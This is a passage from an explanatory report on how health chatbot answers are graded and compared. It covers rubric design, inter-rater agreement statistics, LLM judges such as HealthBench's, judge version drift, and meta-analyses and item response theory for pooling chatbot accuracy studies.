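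In one conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 advised a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.51 by the translated criteria and 0.84 by the adapted ones. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and one of the translated criteria gave credit for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 met the Japanese version.

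Evaluators must next choose which quality to measure. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) put ten questions about emergencies to four chatbots. Five emergency physicians rated the 40 answers on eight qualities, using a scoring sheet that the team wrote itself. The answers got the top rating 85% of the time for clarity, 50% for accuracy and 10% for the reliability of their sources.

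The rating scale and its cut-off also affect the result. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini to judge whether 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy left out important information. The results imply that the model classed about 45% of the answers as incomplete on a three-point scale and about 90% on a five-point scale, compared with 34% for clinicians. The two scales also described their levels differently, so the number of points was not the only cause.

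Graders differ in how strict they are, and each one has more influence on a small panel. If a team replaces one of three graders with someone who rates every answer one point lower, the average falls by 0.33. On a panel of 26, it would fall by 0.04. Graders' backgrounds also matter. The physicians in the study by Yau and colleagues gave the answers top ratings for understandability 85% of the time. Yet a readability formula put the text at about a US eighth- to eleventh-grade level, which the researchers considered too advanced for the average emergency patient.

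Finally, the team has to summarise the ratings. Suppose graders rate 40 answers from 1 to 5, with these results:

| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 18 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The study can correctly report the same ratings as 85% good (4 or above), 45% fully correct (5 only), or a mean of 4.25. Yau and colleagues counted only the top rating, so their 50% for accuracy is not comparable with another team's percentage of answers rated 4 or 5.

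Even with the same cut-off, two studies can report the same share of good answers when their ratings differ in an important way. If 34 answers got a 4 and the other six got a 1, the share of good answers would again be 85%, but the mean would be 3.55 and six answers would be very bad. A paper that prints the number of answers at each rating lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.

### How 71 studies graded answers

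*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people graded answers to health questions. All but one tested ChatGPT. The review sorts the qualities these studies measured into six groups: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Accuracy was the most common, measured in 56 studies, while only 18 assessed safety.

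The panels had five or fewer members in 47 studies, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Such graders may know the subject well, but they may also share habits that doctors in another specialty would question.

Five-point scales were the most common, used in 24 studies, but other studies used scales with three, four, six, ten or twelve points. In 23 studies, researchers wrote their own rubric, a set of criteria for awarding marks. Only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument, meaning a questionnaire that other researchers had already tested, though some combined one with other methods.

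Studies also used the same word to mean different things. The reviewers had to class "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five studies gave no definitions. Reporting guidelines such as CHART can prompt researchers to state their definitions, but those definitions can still differ between studies.

Yang, Ko and Woo argue that no single standard can suit every use of a chatbot. Studies of tools for clinicians checked agreement with guidelines more often than studies of information for the public did (7 of 26, compared with 5 of 45). Studies of public information more often checked whether people could understand the answers (20 of 45, compared with 7 of 26 studies of clinician tools). These differences make sense because a doctor can interpret a technical answer that would confuse a patient.

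This is a good argument against judging every chatbot by the same overall score, but two teams that both study advice to patients could still share a definition of a dangerous answer, and each could add whatever its specialty needs. The reviewers themselves call for standard definitions and clear descriptions of each point on a scale.

### Agreement between graders

Researchers often report how well their graders agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that both graders marked the same, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two people each accept 85% of answers at random, they will agree about three quarters of the time.

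Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. For the three dermatologists who graded ChatGPT's acne answers, kappa is about −0.23.

Suppose two graders each accept 34 of 40 answers. They both accept 32, both reject four and disagree about the other four. Their observed agreement is 36/40, or 0.90. By chance, they would both accept 0.85 × 0.85 of the answers and both reject 0.15 × 0.15, for an expected agreement of 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

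Kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree. The table compares this pair of graders with another pair, who accept nearly every answer. In both pairs, the disagreements split evenly.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 32 | 38 |
| Both reject | 4 | 0 |
| Disagree | 4 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 74.5% | 95.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | −0.03 |
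| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The second pair agrees more often, but because both graders accept almost every answer, they would agree just as often by chance. Gwet's AC1, which Yau and colleagues used, estimates chance agreement differently and avoids this problem. A kappa from one paper therefore can't be compared with an AC1 from another.

Real studies show the same effect. Two graders in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* gave identical clinical ratings to 98.2% of 110 answers, and their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.49. Physicians working with Hisada and colleagues agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion, yet their kappa was slightly higher, at 0.51. Readers need both the percentage and the kappa, preferably with the counts behind them. As chatbots improve and graders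 accept almost every answer, kappa will be a less useful measure of how well the graders agree.

High agreement within a team also does not make its results comparable with another team's. In the invented study with 40 rated answers, suppose one team accepts answers rated 4 or 5 and another accepts only those rated 5. If all graders follow their team's rule perfectly, both teams have a kappa of 1, but one reports accepting 85% of the answers and the other 45%.

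Teams often get their graders to agree by training them together. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, a study of cosmetic dentistry, two specialists practised on 20 answers before grading 160 others, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.85. Such training makes the grading more consistent, but specialists at another clinic could practise on their own 20 answers and learn to apply a different rule just as consistently.

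In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of treatment for chronic kidney disease, one researcher wrote the criteria, cases and correct answers and was also the main grader. A second grader used the same answer key. The paper acknowledges that their agreement shows people can apply the rubric consistently, not that the rubric is right. Checking whether two teams grade alike requires both to grade some of the same answers.

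### HealthBench and its grader

Human grading is slow, so researchers increasingly give the work to an LLM judge. The best-known health example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it.

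The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in all, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a positive number of points for something the answer should contain or a negative number for something it should not. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is then

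score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

A hypothetical rubric for answers about a sudden headache gives 9 points for telling the user to go to hospital, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for explaining the danger, and deducts 8 for recommending a painkiller that could worsen bleeding. An answer that tells the user to go to hospital and explains the danger but recommends the painkiller scores (9 + 5 − 8)/20, or 30%. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

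HealthBench replaces one vague question ("Is this a good answer?") with several narrower ones. Another team can use the same conversations, criteria and judge, which avoids many of the mismatches between hospital studies. HealthBench tests a deployed chatbot only if someone enters the conversations into the product itself.

OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician verdicts from this check. These verdicts covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, usually with two physicians for each. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

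As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a grader misses verdicts or gives wrong ones, and "macro" means that "met" and "not met" count equally. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. But the check used only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it is weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that are each specific to one conversation.

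Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Written criteria may have kept the differences in strictness small, and graders on panels that judge by opinion could differ more.

Missing information made disagreement more common. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous in a way that more information could resolve, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Researchers could therefore make grading somewhat more consistent by writing fuller questions, although patients often send incomplete ones.

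Later benchmarks use the same approach with different content, so a score of 60% on one does not mean the same as 60% on another. ClinConsensus has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each and two judges. *LiveMedBench* (2026) generates its criteria automatically, and its rubric-based judge had a macro F1 of 0.76 against physicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional contains 525 cases based on clinicians' queries.

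### Errors that a rubric misses

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and reassurance about symptoms that needed urgent care. They then graded the original and altered answers using each benchmark's own method.

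On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a success, HealthBench ranked the original above the altered answer 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. HealthBench Professional did little better than guessing. It had only about two criteria per question in this test, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so its criteria were less likely to cover the altered fact.

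Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that reviewers took most seriously and rubrics detected least well. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged.

Planted errors may differ from the ones chatbots make on their own, and the original answers may have contained mistakes too. Still, a physician who writes a rubric in advance can anticipate that a chatbot might fail to recommend an ambulance but can't anticipate every incorrect figure it might give. So two chatbots with equal HealthBench scores could differ in how often they recommend dangerous doses.

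Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against web sources in 380 pairs of answers where the rubrics had missed the planted error and scored both equally. The check flagged the error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong.

DeLucia and colleagues asked three judges whether answers were complete. On the 540 answers that clinicians had annotated, none of the judges did much better than chance at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time, so their agreement on the verdict made the judge look more reliable than its reasons did. For example, a clinician marked an answer incomplete because it didn't warn a pregnant woman about weights that could fall on her abdomen,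 while the judge marked it incomplete because it lacked detail on pre-eclampsia.

### Judges with biases and version numbers

LLM judges also favor answers for reasons unrelated to medical quality. EvidenceAgentBench lists three: position in a comparison, greater length, and authorship by the judge's own model. HealthBench avoids the position problem by grading one answer at a time. Length can still matter, because an answer that mentions more things has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

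A judge that is also one of the models under test may favor its own answers. In the kidney disease study, GPT-5.4 drafted the scores for four models, including itself. It found no clinically incorrect reasoning in its own 100 answers. A physician reviewed every score, but the paper still advises caution about that result until someone repeats the scoring with an independent judge.

Even a judge without these biases is a particular model version, and replacing it can change every score. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded the open model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. Compared with OpenAI's published results, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 lower on the part that uses the general criteria. The study also collected new answers, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

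As a judge, Gemma agreed with the HealthBench physicians almost as well as GPT-4.1 did, with a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.709. Two judges can therefore agree with physicians equally well and still give different totals, because they make different mistakes. The MeditronFO researchers chose not to compare their scores with published HealthBench results.

Other teams found smaller effects. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three judges graded the same answers to 200 Chinese medical consultations, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), grading with GPT-4.1 and with OpenAI's o3 led to the same conclusions about which systems were better. These results suggest that changing the judge is more likely to distort comparisons with scores in an older paper than comparisons between models graded by the same judge.

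Running the same judge twice can change individual verdicts too. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 general prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the whole procedure. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge grade the same answers again by identical criteria, 7.3% of verdicts changed. Researchers who want to know which answers were dangerous should therefore run the judge more than once.

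A judge can also become unavailable partway through a study. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. The team had been sending every judge the same 12 essays at intervals to detect changes, and the model stopped responding. The same check could reveal an unannounced update to a judge accessed through an alias.

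*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of old answers before using it. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, researchers can adjust its scores. If it ranks the answers differently, they need to regrade everything, because no single adjustment will restore the old order. If it can't distinguish good answers from bad, they should not use it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for LLM judges, asks researchers to record the judge's version, settings and date of access, and any plans to maintain or retire it.

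Using a judge with open weights also protects against such changes, and it doesn't necessarily make the grading worse. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations with their physicians' final verdicts. The open model Qwen3.8-27B had an F1 of 0.851, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 (0.850) and higher than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.795).

### Regrading stored answers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by storing every answer. A later team can then mix the old answers with new ones, hide where each came from, and have the same graders mark them all by the same rule.

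Suppose a panel in 2024 accepted 34 of a chatbot's 40 answers (85%). In 2026, another team puts the same questions to the current version, and its panel accepts 32 answers (80%). The new panel also grades the 2024 answers and accepts only 26 (65%). It is stricter than the old panel, and by its standard the chatbot has improved by 15 percentage points, although comparing the two panels' original scores would suggest a slight decline.

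The team can then compare the answers question by question. If six questions went from a rejected answer to an accepted one and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. If ten improved and four got worse, the net gain would still be six, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

Regrading by hand takes time. Hisada and colleagues budgeted 15 minutes per physician to review the criteria for one conversation and grade an answer. At that pace, two physicians would each need 10 hours to regrade 40 answers. To save time, a team could regrade a random sample, or have an LLM judge grade all the answers and physicians check some. The team should mix old and new answers in random order, because graders may become stricter or more lenient as they work.

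Even with the source hidden, graders may recognise an old answer from its style, its length or a reference to an outdated treatment. The team could remove product names and standardise the layout, but if it rewrote the text, it would no longer be grading what the chatbot produced.

Regrading also can't replace data the first team didn't collect, such as repeated answers, the model version or the rest of a conversation. And if two studies used different questions, having the same panel grade both removes the difference in grading but not the difference in difficulty.

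Medical knowledge changes as well. An answer that followed the guidelines in 2024 may be wrong by those of 2026. A team should grade the old chatbot's answers by the 2024 guidelines to learn whether its advice was sound at the time, but grade both chatbots' answers by the current guidelines to learn whether the new one gives better advice for today's patients. Where a guideline has changed, the team can report the grades under both versions so that readers don't mistake new medical evidence for a change in the chatbot's ability.

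## What happens when the studies are pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, which is usually more precise than any single study's. Several teams have now done this with tests of chatbots. They can measure how much the results differ between studies, but they can explain the differences only if the original researchers recorded what may have caused them.

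### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The simplest kind of meta-analysis, the fixed-effect model, assumes that every study measures the same true value and that the results differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of the same wall. Chatbot studies use different questions, versions and graders, so they do not fit this model. Researchers usually pool them with a random-effects model instead:

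study result = overall mean + study deviation + chance

The study deviation is the difference between one study's true score and the overall mean. Suppose the overall mean is 70%. A study with hard questions might have a true score of 62%, a deviation of −8 points, and a lucky run might raise its result by 3 points to 65%. In percentage points, 65 = 70 − 8 + 3.

The variance of the study deviations is τ² (tau squared). Their standard deviation, τ, describes how widely the true scores spread around the mean. Differences among the true scores, beyond chance, are called heterogeneity.

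Most meta-analyses also report I², the share of the variation in results that comes from heterogeneity:

I² = τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

Here *s*² is the typical variance that chance produces within a study. Julian Higgins, who helped introduce I² in 2002, warns that researchers often mistake it for the size of the differences between studies. Higgins and López-López (2025) explain in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that I² rises as studies get larger, even if their true scores differ no more than before. The table shows this for three invented meta-analyses with an overall mean of 70%.

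| τ | Questions per study | Typical chance error (*s*) | I² | Range of about 95% of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 130 | 4 points | 36% | 64% to 76% |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 1 point | 90% | 64% to 76% |
| 12 points | 130 | 4 points | 90% | 46% to 94% |

The second and third have the same I², but the true scores are close together in the second and range from poor to excellent in the third.

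A prediction interval shows the size of the differences more directly. It is the range likely to contain the true score in a new, similar study:

prediction interval = mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the overall mean. The multiplier *t* is close to 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few. Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026) caution in *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* that τ² and the interval are unstable with few studies, and Brini and Leung recommend at least ten studies.

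A confidence interval, by contrast, describes only the uncertainty about the mean, so adding studies makes it narrower. The prediction interval stays wide if the studies really differ. Readers often get only the confidence interval and I². In a 2025 review, *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, only 26% of the meta-analyses reported τ or τ².

### An average of 39 dental studies

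*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 studies of how well chatbots answer questions about dentistry. Mean accuracy was 63.7% (confidence interval 60.3% to 67.1%). I² was 91.5%, and the prediction interval ran from 29.7% to 91.7%.

The confidence interval extends about three points either side of the pooled score. But a dental school that tested a chatbot on its own questions could expect a true score anywhere in the prediction interval, which runs from below a third to above nine tenths. Four times as many studies of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval to about 62% to 65% and leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

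Readers can recover the prediction interval from the paper's value for τ², 0.0287, once they know its scale. Dashti and colleagues did not pool the percentages directly. They used a version of the arcsine transformation, which replaces a proportion *p* with arcsin √*p*, in radians. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, explain its main advantage: the chance variance becomes about 1/(4*n*) for a study with *n* questions, whatever its score. The calculation then has four steps:

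1. The mean of 63.7% becomes arcsin √0.637 = 0.924.
2. The confidence interval, converted in the same way, implies a standard error of about 0.018.
3. The prediction interval is 0.924 ± 2 × √(0.0287 + 0.018²), or 0.583 to 1.265.
4. Squaring the sine of each limit turns it back into a proportion, which gives 30% to 91%.

The small difference from the published interval comes from rounding and from the more complicated "double arcsine" that the team used. The double arcsine has two definitions, one of which gives values twice as large as the other. According to its documentation, metafor, one of the software packages the team used, produces the smaller values. The published interval confirms this, because on the larger scale the same τ² would give an interval of only about 47% to 79%.

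The double arcsine can also go wrong when researchers convert the pooled result back into a percentage, because the conversion uses a single sample size to represent all the studies. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) pooled five studies of hepatitis C with between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. The pooled infection rate came out as zero, although the studies had found infections. The dental studies had 7 to 1,461 questions and mostly middling scores, so the problem is probably much smaller there. Both Schwarzer's group and Lin and Xu recommend models that use the counts of right and wrong answers and avoid this conversion.

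The large τ² also makes the studies' weights more equal. A random-effects model weights each result by 1/(τ² + its chance variance), so the study with 1,461 questions has only about 1.4 times the weight of a study with 20. The extra questions make its score more precise, but the study still uses only one of many question sets that researchers could have chosen.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. Dashti and colleagues analysed each chatbot in a study separately, which gave them roughly 100 results. Chatbots in the same study answered the same questions and had the same graders, so their results are not independent. If each of the 39 studies had supplied only one result, with the same spread, the interval would be about 58% to 69%.

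Differences between chatbots explain only part of the spread. For ChatGPT-4 alone, the pooled score was 73.0% and I² was still 87.2%. Its results ranged from 25.6% on 30 open-ended questions about prosthodontics (crowns, bridges and dentures) to 93.8% on 16 licensing questions. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 95% on 20 open-ended questions that researchers had written themselves about root-canal treatment, 40% on 100 examination questions on the same subject, and 25% on 151 questions from a bank that also covered restorative dentistry.

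Dashti and colleagues defend the pooled estimate by pointing out that high I² is common, with a median of 96.9% in an overview of 134 meta-analyses. But that overview covered studies of disease prevalence, which Higgins and López-López explain can be so large that even trivial differences produce a high I². The dental studies averaged only 85 questions, so an I² above 90% required large differences in their true scores.

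The team also found that leaving out any one study moved the average by no more than about two points. No single study determines the average, which is unsurprising with so many results, but the studies could still disagree with one another.

Brini and Leung argue that researchers should not refuse to pool studies just because the studies differ. A review of telehealth, for example, could combine studies of diabetes and lung disease to estimate the benefit of telehealth in general. The average for the dental studies, however, is hard to interpret because it depends on how often researchers happened to test each chatbot and how hard they made their questions. If more teams had tested ChatGPT-3.5, the average would probably have been lower, even with no change in any of the chatbots.

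### When surgeons' ratings are the data

Most of the dental studies had an answer key or an expert consensus. In Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, "accurate" meant that surgeons had rated an answer highly. The team pooled eight studies of questions about keyhole hip surgery and found that the average share of accurate answers was 88.6% (confidence interval 74.5% to 98.0%, I² 85%).

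The original studies used four different rating scales. To combine them, Ramadanov and colleagues split each scale into acceptable and unacceptable answers. They accepted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and an A or B on a letter-grade scale. This gave every study a percentage of acceptable answers, but it could not make a "B" from one panel equivalent to a "4" from another.

Even studies that used the same scale and cut-off got different results. In one, ten surgeons rated GPT-4o's answers to 20 questions, and all 20 counted as accurate. In another, by Gültekin and colleagues, two surgeons rated its answers to 30 other questions, and 19 (63%) counted as accurate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand comparisons. The second panel may have been stricter, its questions may have been harder, or OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the tests.

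Splitting the scale may also have reversed a finding. Gültekin and colleagues concluded in their title that giving GPT-4o a research tool improved its accuracy, but in the counts that Ramadanov and colleagues pooled, the number of accurate answers appears to fall from 19 to 16 with the tool. This can happen because an average rating can rise even as fewer answers reach the cut-off.

Ramadanov and colleagues repeated the analysis without this study. The pooled scores rose and I² fell, in some analyses to zero, which they took as support for their main findings. But removing the results that disagree makes any set of studies look more consistent, and it does not show which panel was right.

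The same study, by Gültekin and colleagues, also determines whether newer versions look better. Ramadanov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and later versions performed better than GPT-3.5, but their counts add up to 44 accurate answers out of 52 for GPT-3.5 (85%) and 116 out of 142 for later versions (82%). Excluding Gültekin and colleagues' study raises the later versions to 81 out of 82 (99%). One of the eight studies compared the versions directly, putting the same 12 questions to both and having the same three surgeons rate the answers. GPT-3.5 got 9 right and GPT-4 got 11. The comparison is fair, but 12 questions are far too few to establish which version is better.

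Some studies also used questions of doubtful value. In two of the eight, ChatGPT wrote the questions, and all 45 of its answers counted as accurate. None of 69 answers counted as unsafe, but by the formula in the section on chance, this is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The studies also included no high-risk cases.

### A clearer result from multiple-choice questions

The best evidence that chatbot studies can add up comes from Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*. They pooled 207 results from 41 articles in which researchers had given chatbots English multiple-choice questions on subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, at the level of the first US medical licensing exam. The results for OpenAI's models improved steadily:

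| Versions | Pooled score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |

The three intervals don't overlap. Cheverko and colleagues then used meta-regression, which tests whether a recorded feature of the studies is associated with their results. The chatbot's version explained 54.9% of the variance. They also tested whether a question set included other kinds of questions, such as ones with images, whether the questions described a patient, where the questions came from, and how likely the chatbot was to be able to find the answers online. None of these explained more than 3%.

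The probability of a right answer was 59% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for the newest group, about one and a half times as high. The paper describes the newest group as more than six times as likely to answer correctly, which misreads an odds ratio of 6.36 as a ratio of probabilities. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and 9 for the newest group.

This meta-analysis succeeded where the other two struggled mainly because of what its studies had in common. Each question had one correct answer in a key, so a strict panel could not lower the score. The original researchers had recorded at least the generation of the model they tested. Cheverko and colleagues also made the studies more alike by using only the first run of each test and only plain prompts, without worked examples or special preparation.

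Because of these exclusions, the analysis couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs or between prompts. The finding that no other factor explained more than 3% of the variance therefore doesn't show that prompts are unimportant. Nearly half of the variance also remains unexplained. In studies the paper cites, GPT-4's scores in physiology alone ranged from 50% to 92%.

A rough version label was enough here because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 23 points apart. In the audit described earlier, moving from GPT 5.3 to GPT 5.4 changed scores by an average of 4.5 points, which would be hard to detect among studies with a median of 31 questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old. And as the trial with 1,298 people showed, a good score on exam questions does not reliably predict what happens when patients use the chatbot.

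Even with answer keys, pooled scores are a weak basis for ranking products that different teams tested on different questions. Microsoft Copilot had the highest pooled score in the dental meta-analysis (75%) but the lowest among the five companies' newer models in the meta-analysis by Cheverko and colleagues (69%). The dental score had a confidence interval of 14% to 100%, so it could hardly support any ranking.

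### Why nobody can adjust for missing details

A meta-regression requires the value of each factor in every study. Suppose ten studies each report a score for "ChatGPT". Five tested GPT-3.5, with a true score of 60%, and five tested GPT-4, with a true score of 80%. If the papers report the version, an analyst can use meta-regression to attribute the difference to it. Otherwise, the analyst finds a mean of 70% and a τ of about 10 points, and cannot tell whether the versions, the questions or the graders caused the spread.

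The analyst could guess that the high scores came from GPT-4, but using that guess to explain the scores would be circular. Writing to the researchers sometimes helps, as when Ramadanov and colleagues obtained unpublished counts from one team, but researchers can't supply details they never recorded.

Analysts can also leave out the studies with missing details, as Cheverko and colleagues did for each factor they tested. This makes the comparison cleaner but smaller. The remaining studies may not be typical, because teams that describe their questions carefully may also write harder questions or grade more strictly.

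Dashti and colleagues named the source and format of the questions as likely causes of the spread in dental scores. They didn't test either in a meta-regression because the studies had reported them inconsistently. According to their summary of the studies, 12 of the 13 question sets from official exams were multiple-choice, while 16 of the 21 sets that researchers wrote themselves were open-ended. Even with better reporting, an analyst could hardly have told whether the source or the format was responsible for a difference in scores between the two groups.

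The number of studies is another limit. Brini and Leung recommend at least ten studies for each factor in a meta-regression, so testing all six inputs to a score would take about 60 studies, and more if an input has several categories, as the version does. Even then, the result would only be an association, because nobody assigned the versions or graders to the studies at random. A single team can learn more about an input's effect by changing only that input than an analyst can from dozens of studies that differ in every input.

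### Linking studies through shared questions

Researchers can make different question sets comparable by including some of the same questions in each. School examiners have long used this method to compare students who took different versions of an exam. Suppose Studies A and B, the invented pair from the first section, shared 20 questions and used the same prompts and grading rule.

| | 20 shared questions | Other questions | Total |
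|---|---|---|---|
| Study A's chatbot | 16 right (80%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 34 of 40 right (85%) |
| Study B's chatbot | 16 right (80%) | 19 of 30 right (63%) | 35 of 50 right (70%) |

The two chatbots did equally well on the shared questions. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the other questions, which suggests that Study B's were harder and that its chatbot was no worse.

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and licensing exams, turns this reasoning into a formula. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that chatbot *i* answers question *j* correctly is

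P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the chatbot's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If the ability is one unit higher, the probability is 73%.

For simplicity, this example treats all the questions in each group as equally difficult and sets the difficulty of the shared ones to zero. Both chatbots scored 80% on the shared questions, which gives each an ability of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Study A's chatbot got 90% of its other questions right, so their difficulty is 1.39 − ln(0.9/0.1) = −0.81. The same calculation for Study B's other questions gives 0.84. The model then predicts that Study A's chatbot would have scored about 70% on Study B's questions, and Study B's chatbot about 85% on Study A's.

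Twenty questions are too few to make these predictions reliable. When both chatbots get 16 of 20 questions right, the 95% interval for the difference between their true scores runs from about −25 to +25 points. The interval would be narrower if both tended to miss the same questions, but Study B's chatbot could still be much worse than Study A's. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 120 shared questions, and 5 points would take about 490.

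The Rasch model also assumes that questions that are hard for one chatbot are hard for another. This assumption may fail if a chatbot knows drug doses well but handles emergencies badly. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) proposes a model with several abilities instead of one, which can describe such differences but needs more data to fit.

If Study A published its questions and answers, the chatbot tested in Study B may have been trained on them. The chatbot would then do unusually well on the questions the two studies share, making Study B's other questions look harder than they are.

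Two studies that share no questions can still be linked if the same model answers both sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this works especially well for language models, because one model can answer every question, which is rarely practical for a human test-taker. A later team could give the questions from two old studies to one open-weight model. If the model got 80% right on the first set and 60% on the second, the second set was probably harder, at least for that model. The team would need the published questions and one grading rule for both sets, but not access to the original chatbots. It should choose a model that gets a fair number of questions wrong, since a model that gets everything right can't show which set is harder.

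### Results from models that no longer exist

Developers replace models so quickly that pooling old results may seem pointless. Dashti and colleagues searched for studies in January 2025 and published their meta-analysis in May 2026. Most of their results concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by publication OpenAI had removed even the later GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate applies to the versions in the literature, not to newer ones.

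The objection is right about one use of a meta-analysis, which is choosing a chatbot today. An average of results from old versions is not a reliable basis for that choice, however many studies went into it. Even a small recent test of the current product would be more useful.

But nobody can measure progress without old results. The meta-analysis by Cheverko and colleagues shows a rise from 59% to 90% because it includes models that people no longer use. An average across all the versions would have hidden this rise.

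Old results also help readers interpret a new score. If earlier chatbots got 50% and 70% of a set of questions right, and a new one gets 90%, the new one is probably better. But if the earlier ones all got 95%, readers can learn little about the new one from a score of 96%, because the questions were too easy to separate good chatbots from better ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this idea into practice for AI models in general. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, and many pairs of models had taken none in common. The researchers linked the tests through the models that had taken several of them, using the formula

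score = 1/(1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

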